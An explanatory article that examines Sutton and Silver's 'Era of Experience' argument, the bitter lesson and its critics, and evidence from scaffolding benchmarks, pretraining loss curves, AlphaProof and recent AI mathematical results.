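# Sutton and Silver's "Era of Experience": the argument that AI agents will learn from reward rather than human data

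## What is the bitter lesson, and what does learning from experience mean?

The bitter lesson is the claim, drawn from the history of artificial intelligence (AI), that general methods using more and more computation beat methods built on researchers' own knowledge in the long run. The name comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award for his part in inventing reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error which actions increase a numerical reward. His former student David Silver worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the programs that became stronger than any human at the board game Go. In 2025 the two wrote "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which builds on the lesson to describe agents that improve through action and feedback, as The Decoder reported in *The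 next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

### Learning from reward

In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton describes experience as a stream in which the agent repeatedly senses, acts and gets a reward for as long as it runs. Learning means changing its actions to increase the rewards.

Sutton divides an agent that learns from experience into four parts. The policy chooses what to do in each situation. The value function predicts, as a single number, how much reward will follow from the present situation. Perception builds the agent's sense of what situation it is in. The world model, which Sutton calls the transition model, predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action, and it can be as abstract as a person's knowledge of how to get from California to Edmonton. The agent learns its world model from everything it observes, of which reward is only a small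 part, and this is Sutton's answer to the worry that reward, a single number, provides too little information to learn much from.

An agent needs a value function because most rewards come late. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and it arrives dozens of moves after the move that mattered. Temporal-difference learning, one of Sutton's inventions, removes the wait by letting each prediction correct the one before it. His own example is the capture of a piece. Suppose the value function puts the chance of winning at 0.5, the agent takes a piece, and the prediction rises to 0.7. The capture itself pays nothing. The temporal-difference error is then

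reward + new prediction − old prediction = 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2

The general formula multiplies the new prediction by a discount factor, which makes distant rewards count for less; in a game like chess the factor can be 1. The agent uses the error to raise the old prediction, from 0.5 to 0.52 if the step size is 0.1, and to make the policy more likely to choose that capture in similar positions. It makes both updates at once, before the game ends. If the value function had already accounted for the capture, the earlier prediction would have been near 0.7, the error would have been near zero, and the agent would have had almost nothing to learn. The method depends on accurate predictions. An agent that overrates captured pieces will reinforce greedy moves until it has lost enough games to bring its predictions down.

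Training a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts with pretraining, in which a neural network repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the real continuation more probable. Reward comes in a second stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. For mathematics or programming, developers can reward answers that are verified as correct, without using human judges. This second stage initially cost little compared with pretraining. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about $1 million on this stage for its R1 model, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions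 on pretraining a single model.

### The argument of 2019

Sutton's argument starts from the fact that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Over the few years of a research project, however, the available computer hardly changes, so the quickest way to improve a program is to put in what experts know. Sutton complains that researchers work as if the computer would never change, when "massively more computation" is always on its way. Encoding knowledge takes effort away from using the computation, and the encoded knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make the computation harder to use later.

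Sutton offers four cases. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they objected that brute force was not how people played. Twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with a value function that the program learned by playing itself. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did more computation. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more computation. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges, cylinders or hand-designed features, then replaced them with neural networks that learn their own features.

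Sutton draws a four-step pattern from these cases. Researchers build their knowledge into a system. This helps in the short term and pleases the researchers. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way. The breakthrough finally comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search (trying out many possible courses of action and comparing them) and learning. Sutton singles out these two methods because they seem able to make use of any amount of computation. He expects the pattern to continue because the contents of minds are endlessly complicated, so he argues that designers should build in only the methods that can find such complexity.

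AlphaZero is the example Sutton returns to with the most satisfaction. Noam Brown of OpenAI explains on Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that its predecessor, AlphaGo, first trained on human games of Go, then gained a great deal from search during play, and then went far past human level through self-play. AlphaZero left out the human games and was stronger, and Sutton credits the improvement to that omission. As a chess player, he was impressed by how readily AlphaZero gives up pieces for a better position, which would be a blunder under a hand-written rule that counted pieces. In 2026 he said on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the result had made him feel vindicated, though it "could have gone either way". Brown warns that self-play reliably leads to a policy no opponent can beat on average only in two-player games where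 one side's gain is the other's loss, and that most real situations are not like this.

The bitter lesson is a generalization from history, with a proposed cause. Sutton picked the four fields after he knew how they had turned out, and he does not look for fields where expert knowledge kept winning. Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, notes that the four fields also have goals that are easy to measure. A game of Go has a winner, and anyone can check a transcript against a recording. In a company, people disagree about what good work is, and much of what goes into it is never recorded as data. The history therefore supports a narrower claim, that computation has won in fields where success could be defined precisely.

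Sutton claims less for the bitter lesson than many of his readers do. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that approaches built on human knowledge have historically lost to those built on computation. Sutton's essay supports the soft reading. When Patel asked whether the lesson would still hold after human-level AI arrived, Sutton replied that it was an observation about one 70-year period and "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

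### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay about a week after it came out. Most of the six points in his *A Better Lesson* argue that deep learning still relies on human ingenuity, but in places Sutton doesn't count. In image recognition, deep learning's showpiece, people designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in the frame. People also choose the architecture and training regime for each new problem. They label the millions of training images too, which Brooks regards as another way of building in knowledge. When nobody builds in something that human vision relies on, such as a steady sense of colour, the network can mistake a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks's other objections concern the amount of data, money and electricity that deep learning uses.

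The winning systems still contain quite a lot of human design. Sutton concedes in his essay that convolution is an example. AlphaZero learned without human games, but its developers gave it the rules, so it could work out exactly which position each move leads to. Sutton himself says that games are special because "we know the model". He also told Patel that today's networks can apply what they have learned to new situations because researchers tried one thing after another until something worked.

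Brooks is right about the amount of human ingenuity involved, but he doesn't separate supplying part of the answer from other kinds of ingenuity, and Sutton's argument depends on that distinction. Convolution carries no information about what a picture shows, whereas a hand-made edge detector is a guess about which patterns in it matter. Similarly, the rules of Go define the problem, while a library of expert openings would be part of the answer. Sutton's four cases are about people supplying parts of the answer. Labels are harder for his argument to explain, and LLMs are harder still, because they rely on both enormous computation and enormous amounts of human knowledge.

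Sutton's 2026 restatement of the lesson answers some of these objections. He said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that the lesson does not rule out "fancy algorithms", but requires them to scale with computation. In a lecture at MIT that May, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he predicted that future textbooks would recommend building in "some good domain knowledge". This answers the objection that people still design architectures, but not the objections about the cost of computation and the electricity it uses. Brooks reported that computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. Sutton's premise is broader, since it concerns the price of computation from any source, and in 2026 he still expected a doubling every 18 months, or about a hundredfold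 increase in ten years. If that growth stopped, the reason he gives for the lesson would no longer hold, whatever the historical record showed. Brooks also compared the 2,500 watts used by a self-driving car's computers with the 20 watts used by a human brain. Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, has since set a target of running a trillion-parameter mind on 20 watts. His co-founder, Khurram Javed, says this is impossible with current technology but possible in five to ten years.

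### Does the lesson apply to scaffolds?

A scaffold, or harness, is a program that people write around a model to split up its task, call tools or store its notes. Sutton's essay does not mention scaffolds, but others have applied the bitter lesson to them, including the engineer Lance Martin (2025), who draws on his own experience. In 2024 Martin built a research assistant that always divided a question into report sections and had separate workers write them in parallel. It did not let the model call tools, because models then did so unreliably. Within months they had become good at it, but the design still prevented it. Martin removed the structure in stages and got better reports. Brown expects scaffolds in general to be "washed away by scale", and cites a precedent. Engineers used to chain many calls to GPT-4o to get something like reasoning, and then reasoning models did it when simply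 given the question. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes scaffolds as collections of assumptions about what the model cannot do, which become outdated as it improves. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared the limit of the text it could hold, so engineers added a routine that cleared its context. They had to reconsider the routine with the next model, Opus 4.5.

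If the inference is right, an elaborate scaffold should add less over a minimal one as models get stronger. Nearly all the measurements come from programming, and they mostly support this prediction. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. With Opus 4.5, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines reaches 76.8% and a far richer one 77.6%. The older range covers more scaffolds, which exaggerates the contrast. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, measured how long a task Opus 4.5 could manage with Anthropic's product Claude Code and with a bare loop of acting and looking at the result. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of statistical resamplings, about what chance would produce if the two were equally good.

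The most careful comparison is in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models on 642 software tasks. Each model ran in a scaffold with a single tool (mini-swe-agent) and in two richer ones. The figures in brackets show how many of the 51 hardest tasks were solved.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
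| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

The better of the two rich scaffolds raises scores by between 0.2 and 1.7 points, and the worse one can lower them by nearly six. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference. The hard tasks leave more room, but even there the gain is at most three tasks. Across all the runs, the choice of scaffold explains 0.3% of the variation in success.

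Elaborate scaffolds make agents more efficient. In *LoLBench* (2026), a test on long tasks in large software systems, Opus 5 solved 14 tasks in both Claude Code and a minimal scaffold, but the minimal scaffold cost 2.8 times as much. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Success rates were within eight percentage points of each other, but the text consumed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. These results fit a hypothesis in *Harness Engineering* (2026) that an agent needs some minimum of scaffolding to work at all, that the first few tools then improve it sharply, and that further scaffolding improves safety and convenience but has little effect on how many tasks get done.

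Some evidence points the other way. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model solved 147 software issues in its best scaffold, but it solved 184 in at least one scaffold. Part of that gap is luck, because a model often gets a different result when it retries a task in the same scaffold. But luck does not explain why the model solved only 102 to 119 issues in each of the other scaffolds. Engineers who hit a ceiling also don't always return to simpler designs. An Anthropic engineer used scaffolding to raise Claude's results "well above baseline", then stalled and responded with a more complex design that used several agents.

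Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, rejects the inference altogether. Zhang thinks that current models can do much more than people get out of them, and that the language models of the near future will be what people now call scaffolds, such as a program in which a model can call itself repeatedly on parts of a long text. This need not contradict Sutton, who objects to knowledge that people write in by hand, because scaffolds can also be produced by computation. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for other models, and the scaffolds worked better the more reasoning it did while writing them.

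## What does "Welcome to the Era of Experience" predict, and have its premises held?

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that the next generation of AI agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own interaction with the world. They wrote the essay as a chapter for *Designing an Intelligence*, an MIT Press book, and released it as a preprint in April 2025. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

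1. In mathematics, programming and science, AI developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. Progress from imitating such data is already slowing.
2. New theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people understand, so existing human data does not contain them.
3. Any fixed procedure for making artificial training data helps only for a while, because an improving model outgrows it.
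4. So agents need data that gets better as they do, and they can generate it by acting and learning from what happens.

AlphaZero shows how agents are supposed to improve by learning from experience. It played against itself, so each improvement also gave it a stronger opponent to learn from.

The second premise is weaker for mathematics than for the other sciences. A theorem that nobody has proved is missing from human text, but it follows from axioms that are in the text, so a system trained only on text might still derive it. Reading usually isn't enough to determine the strength of an alloy that nobody has made. The essay's claim about LLMs is also narrower than its tone suggests. Silver and Sutton say that imitating humans "in isolation" is unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. Today's leading models combine imitation with reinforcement learning,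 so their successes don't directly contradict this claim.

### Three eras

Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI by how much of the field's effort and computation went into reinforcement learning, which they show in a rough sketch, without data. In the era of simulation, agents learned by trial and error in simulators that supplied an exact reward. They equalled or beat people at backgammon, Go, poker, StarCraft II and the racing game Gran Turismo, and AlphaZero found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. But the agents never moved from these closed problems to real situations, which involve many goals at once, most of them hard to define.

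In the era of human data, AI gained enough breadth for one LLM to write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. Silver and Sutton think it lost the ability to discover things in the process. The field also stopped using many reinforcement learning methods. RLHF used human judges in place of a value function. There was less need for exploration because models absorbed knowledge from text, and less need for world models because they reasoned in human terms. Silver and Sutton expect the era of experience to combine AlphaZero's capacity for discovery with the breadth of an LLM.

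Sutton and Silver think today's technology is already a sufficient foundation, "with appropriately chosen algorithms". That is a large qualification, because later in the essay they call for new ways to estimate value over long streams, explore the real world, build world models and reason over longer stretches of time.

### Four features of an agent that learns from experience

The first feature is the stream, meaning that the agents Silver and Sutton describe would run for months or years. A chatbot typically carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next and aims only to answer the current question. A health agent connected to a user's wearable devices could track sleep, activity and diet, and revise its advice as trends emerged. A science agent looking for a new material could spend a long time on observations and simulations before proposing an experiment. Such agents could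 accept a step that does short-term harm if it helped to reach a distant goal.

According to a footnote in the essay, agents can adapt "by any means", including within the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries a different fix is learning from experience in this sense, even though its weights stay the same. This loose definition makes the prediction more plausible but harder to disprove, because many existing products already meet it for the length of a task.

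The second feature concerns actions and observations. A chatbot receives text from a person and returns text. The new agents would also operate a computer through the screen, call other programs directly, and use digital controls to point a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory. This part of the prediction has held up best, at least for software. In early 2025, agents that could operate a computer were prototypes. By 2026, models needed only a single tool to solve most of a large set of software tasks, as the SWE-Bench Pro V2 results show.

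The third feature is grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, an expert judges the action before seeing its consequences. An agent that teaches Spanish might get its reward from the student's exam results, and one looking for stronger materials from measurements of tensile strength. Silver and Sutton argue that judging in advance limits performance, because an agent can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. The limit may be quite high, since people often recognise a better answer than they could have written, but it exists wherever an idea looks bad until someone tries it.

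People can still supply grounded rewards if they judge an action after it has had its effect. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is measuring a consequence, while a pastry chef's approval based on reading the recipe is prejudgement. Users could also influence which measurements count towards the reward, so the essay doesn't propose leaving an agent to maximise a single number such as profit.

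Waiting for consequences slows learning. A program can check millions of proofs in the time a patient takes to respond to a treatment, and Silver and Sutton concede that drug trials "cannot be completed overnight". Experience will therefore be plentiful in some fields and scarce in others, however good the learning algorithm is.

The last feature is planning and reasoning that need not resemble human thought. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, for example, a health assistant could use its world model to predict how each suggestion would affect the user's heart rate and sleep. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for such computation, and expect agents to find more efficient ones. They also worry that agents trained on human reasoning will inherit its mistakes. An agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem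 in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each stage by experimenting.

That history is good evidence that reasoning needs contact with the world, but poor evidence that it needs a non-human language, because the people who replaced Newton's mechanics used ordinary language and mathematics.

### AlphaProof

The essay's main evidence that the transition has begun is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. According to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof joins a pretrained language model to the AlphaZero algorithm. It tries to prove or disprove a statement by searching through possible proof steps. Each proof that Lean verifies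 reinforces the language model, which gets better at harder problems. The reward is about as well grounded as a reward can be, because Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it.

According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more, or about a thousand for every human proof. This ratio leaves out other human contributions. The language model had already learned from pretraining, and the training problems came from outside the system. A version of Gemini, Google's LLM, translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Nature Asia's press release on the AlphaProof paper in *Nature*, puts the number of translated statements at 80 million. If both figures describe the same collection, the translator produced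 an average of about 80 formal versions of each problem.

| Ingredient | Where it came from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Starting proofs | Human mathematicians | About 100,000 |
| Problems in ordinary mathematical language | Existing problems | About 1 million |
| Formal statements | Translation by Gemini | 80 million |
| Further proofs | AlphaProof's own search | About 100 million |

People supplied most of the questions, and AlphaProof found most of the answers through experience. During the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, it also generated its own variations of the contest problems and learned from proving them until it could solve the originals. This is the system's clearest example of data that adjusts to what the learner needs.

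AlphaProof solved three of the six Olympiad problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. The essay credits AlphaProof with the medal, but AlphaProof scored only 21 of those points. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

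AlphaGeometry 2 is some evidence against the third premise. Google DeepMind trained its language model on ten times as much synthetic data as its predecessor's, and the share of past Olympiad geometry problems the system could solve rose from 53% to 83%. Part of the improvement came from a much faster symbolic engine and a new way of combining searches. But training on synthetic data, which Silver and Sutton expect models to outgrow quickly, was still producing gains in geometry.

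AlphaProof supports their conclusion for fields where a machine can check answers easily and with certainty. A health agent has no checker like Lean. Even within mathematics, AlphaProof has limitations on difficult problems of other kinds, according to the *Nature* paper.

### Is progress from human data slowing down?

When Silver and Sutton wrote that progress from human data was "demonstrably slowing", outsiders had little data with which to check. In November 2026 OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expresses the loss as log-perplexity:

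log-perplexity = −average of log(probability given to the piece of text that actually came next)

OpenAI tested its models on its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model. Lower values are better. If the logarithms are natural, the three models typically gave the correct continuation a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

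Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI models released since 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The first rate adds up to only about 0.07 over more than three years, slightly less than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. A fitted line hides differences between individual models, but this one suggests that OpenAI's pretraining made little progress for a long time after GPT-4. Silver and Sutton therefore seem to have described early 2025 correctly, at least at one company, but as a forecast their claim held for less than a year. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same data as confirmation that pretraining can still improve. Anthropic's loss curve,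 which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also falls over time.

The most direct evidence on whether the jump came from better data or better methods covers the years before it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times more compute-efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more compute-efficient. The newer data came from broader collection of web pages and from better extraction and filtering. This complicates the first premise, because the supply of useful human data depends partly on how well developers can find the useful parts. However, the experiment used very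 little compute by the standards of the leading laboratories, and the balance could be different in their largest models.

The explanations for 2026 are only informed guesses. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests a mundane one: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to a large stock of unused computing power. The post cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment that also attributes much of the speedup in AI research to more efficient use of computation.

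Better methods and more computation are thus the leading explanations for the recent gains, and neither requires new human text. Human data may well be running short, as the essay claims, without slowing pretraining. A loss curve also can't show how much of the training text came from other models. If much of it did, the gains would be weaker evidence about learning from human data than they appear to be.

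### How much does reward add to pretraining?

Pachocki's view is nearly the opposite of Silver and Sutton's. He thinks modern AI techniques are mostly "*harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this view, reinforcement learning draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining.

A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that reward does more than that. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI similarly found that capabilities across the industry improved about two to three times faster once reasoning models arrived, but it can't isolate the cause, because developers started using more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer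 and written reasoning within the same few months. One of its four measures, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, the gains from reward have been largest on the kinds of task developers train for, which falls short of the general ability Silver and Sutton have in mind.

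Pretraining loss is an imperfect guide to ability in the other direction too. Two broader indexes of capability showed no break similar to the sharp improvement in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that the explanation may lie in how well different models use long outputs, such as extended reasoning.

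### Discoveries beyond human knowledge

Mathematics is the best test of whether AI can go beyond what people know, because others can check a proof and tell whether it is new. In 2025 the results were still modest. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In this Google DeepMind system, an LLM proposes programs and an automatic scorer selects the best for further changes. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of the problems and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work.

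The results of 2026 are much stronger. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026). In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). Neither result was in any human data. Silver and Sutton were right that machines would go beyond existing knowledge, and this happened within about a year of the essay.

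It is less clear that experience is responsible. OpenAI links its mathematical breakthroughs to pretraining. According to overfeed.news' summary of Pachocki's post, a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". That number describes the model before any reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it how much reinforcement learning followed, which problems it used, or whether a proof checker, a person or another model decided the reward. The better base model may have caused the breakthroughs, or it may have made reinforcement learning more effective.

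The proofs were also found differently from AlphaProof's. AlphaProof searches inside Lean, which checks its steps as it goes. OpenAI's models found the proof of the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, and the Lean version followed a day later. The search apparently did not depend on a formal checker, although the models' earlier training may have.

### Ineffable Intelligence

All the systems behind these mathematical results were first trained on human text. Silver has founded a company in London, Ineffable Intelligence, to build one that learns without it. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investor Sequoia Capital says the company is working on a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to major intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining or imitation.

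This is a more radical bet than the essay's. AlphaProof started with a pretrained language model and 100,000 human proofs, and Silver and Sutton presented it as an example of what was coming. The superlearner is also supposed to learn "in a world built to teach it", which sounds closer to the era of simulation than to an agent working among real people and laboratories. According to the essay, agents trained in simulators failed to progress to open-ended problems. Silver now needs a simulated world rich enough for the agent's knowledge to carry over to the real one.

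AlphaZero is a precedent, but its developers could give it the complete rules of Go in a few lines of code. Nobody can write complete rules for chemistry or a company, and the more designers add to an artificial world to make it realistic, the more human knowledge they end up giving the superlearner.

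## Are large language models the wrong place to start?

Silver's company is betting that agents can do without human text, and Sutton argues that they should. In September 2025 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs begin "in the wrong place". Patel thought an agent could start from an LLM and then learn from experience. Sutton makes several separate claims, some much stronger than others.

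### Goals and ground truth

Sutton follows John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In his view, a pretrained LLM doesn't meet this definition, because predicting the next piece of text changes nothing in the world. He also argues that it lacks ground truth, meaning anything that settles whether an answer was right. A reinforcement learning agent can test what people have told it, because the right action is the one that brings reward, whereas a pretrained model's predictions are only compared with what somebody wrote next. Sutton therefore rejects the common description of pretraining as a prior, an initial belief for experience to correct, because he says a belief has to be about something that could show it to be wrong.

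Patel replied that training doesn't end with pretraining, and that a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because it involves working out the consequences of given assumptions, much like planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. But he conceded that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. His claim that language models have no goals is therefore true of models that have only been pretrained, but false of those that have since had reinforcement learning. He also can't object that developers chose the goal, because he told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary".

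The better objection is that an agent trained on such goals still isn't finding out for itself what is worth learning. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel restated Sutton's position as strongly as he could. He called the tasks that companies use for reinforcement learning "human furnished playgrounds", built to teach skills that somebody had already picked.

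### Predicting people or predicting the world

Sutton's second claim is that LLMs predict what a person would say, not what will happen. Patel pointed out that an LLM, if asked, will predict how a user is likely to respond. Sutton didn't count this as prediction, because the model doesn't change if the user responds differently. Patel then suggested that pretraining itself involves predicting and adjusting to surprises. Sutton replied that the next piece of text is the model's own action, not the world's response to it.

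That view of text is too narrow, because text often records what followed an action. A transcript shows how the other person answered, and a programming forum shows which error message followed which command. A network that predicts such passages well has learned something about consequences, although only from other people's actions and only where someone wrote down the result. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel added that people who refuse to call this a world model are defining the term by how a system learned and ignoring what it can do. He thinks the useful question is whether a model of people helps an agent start learning from ground truth.

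Sutton's own field has a related gap. He said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that no system had learned a world model and then planned with it, though he suspected someone might find a counterexample. Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovered itself. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because Google DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of each game it played and planned with it.

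### Do animals learn by imitation?

Sutton says that supervised learning, in which a learner gets examples of the correct output, does not happen in nature. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them which muscles to use. Javed gives the example of saying the word "Paris". If he moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound, so he has to discover the right movements himself. Sutton considers school a late and unusual addition. He told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

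Patel answered by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural learning. Hunting a seal in the Arctic involves many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and no individual could work them all out by reasoning. Young hunters have to copy their elders, perhaps with small changes. Sutton agreed with this account but called imitation "a small thing" on top of trial and error and prediction. Imitation may be a small part of the learning mechanism, but without it each generation would have to rediscover how to hunt seals.

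The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a more damaging reply in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He accepts that animals don't learn by supervised learning, since they watch others but nobody moves their muscles for them. However, he denies that they start from nothing. A zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it had to begin with random muscle movements. Evolution has already produced most of this ability, and the zebra's DNA encodes it. AI developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on a great deal of text, and Karpathy calls this pretraining "our crappy evolution".

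Sutton is probably right about how animals learn during their lives, but we can't infer from this where an artificial network's initial weights should come from. He also expects people to copy a trained agent and let the copy continue learning, so the copy would begin with knowledge it had not gained itself.

Karpathy's title refers to his view that LLM researchers are summoning "ghosts", imperfect replicas distilled from human documents, rather than building animals. He thinks further training could make the ghosts more like animals, or the two could always differ, as planes do from birds.

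### The big world hypothesis

Sutton's strongest claim against LLMs is that they don't learn after training. An LLM can talk to millions of people without any change to its weights. He considers this a basic defect because of the big world hypothesis, the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. The argument for the hypothesis is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds can't fully model each other. An agent must therefore rely on rough approximations, and the best ones depend on the part of the world it is in. New employees, for example, become useful by learning one client's preferences and one company's habits, which no training set could have covered in advance.

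Sutton uses the same hypothesis against synthetic data. Any program that generates such data describes a small world that leaves out the wear in a particular robot's motors or the thoughts of the person across the table. When an interviewer on Sequoia Capital's podcast mentioned self-driving car companies that train mainly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers had worked on the simulators. People had to find and correct each mismatch between the simulators and real roads. Javed wants agents to learn their own simulators so that they can correct them from experience.

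The usual reply is that LLMs do learn in use, through their context. Karpathy notes that a few examples in a prompt can change how a model performs a task, and that agents can keep notes in files between sessions. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested that models might one day teach themselves by calling a fine-tuning program as a tool. But he accepts that people learn far more from a day at work than models learn from a reward for success or failure. Such a reward provides about one bit of information per attempt, and an attempt can be tens of thousands of tokens (pieces of text) long.

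The big world hypothesis implies that an agent must keep adapting, but not that it must change its weights to do so. Javed argues for changing the weights because an agent's skills can depend on assumptions that stop being true. People who lose the sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, because the way they walk relies on it. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. An LLM could learn from a note in its context window that one of its assumptions was out of date, but the skills built on that assumption would remain in its weights. Notes might be enough for recording a client's preferences, but much less useful for rebuilding a skill.

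### Are LLMs an example of the bitter lesson?

Many LLM researchers see their models as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson, because performance has risen with computation. Sutton told Patel that the models might instead become another example of what the lesson warns against, since systems that learn from experience could overtake them when the supply of human knowledge runs out. He admitted that starting with human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice it always has been. He speculated that this is because people become psychologically locked into that approach.

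Go supports Sutton's argument less than it seems to. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel pointed out that training on human games hadn't kept AlphaGo from becoming superhuman, and that AlphaZero also used much more computation. He concludes that human data stops helping much at sufficient scale but isn't necessarily harmful. Patel borrows a comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. Fossil fuels will run out, but nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without them. Patel expects LLMs to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build successors closer to Sutton's design, so he and Sutton disagree more about how to get to such systems than about whether they will be built.

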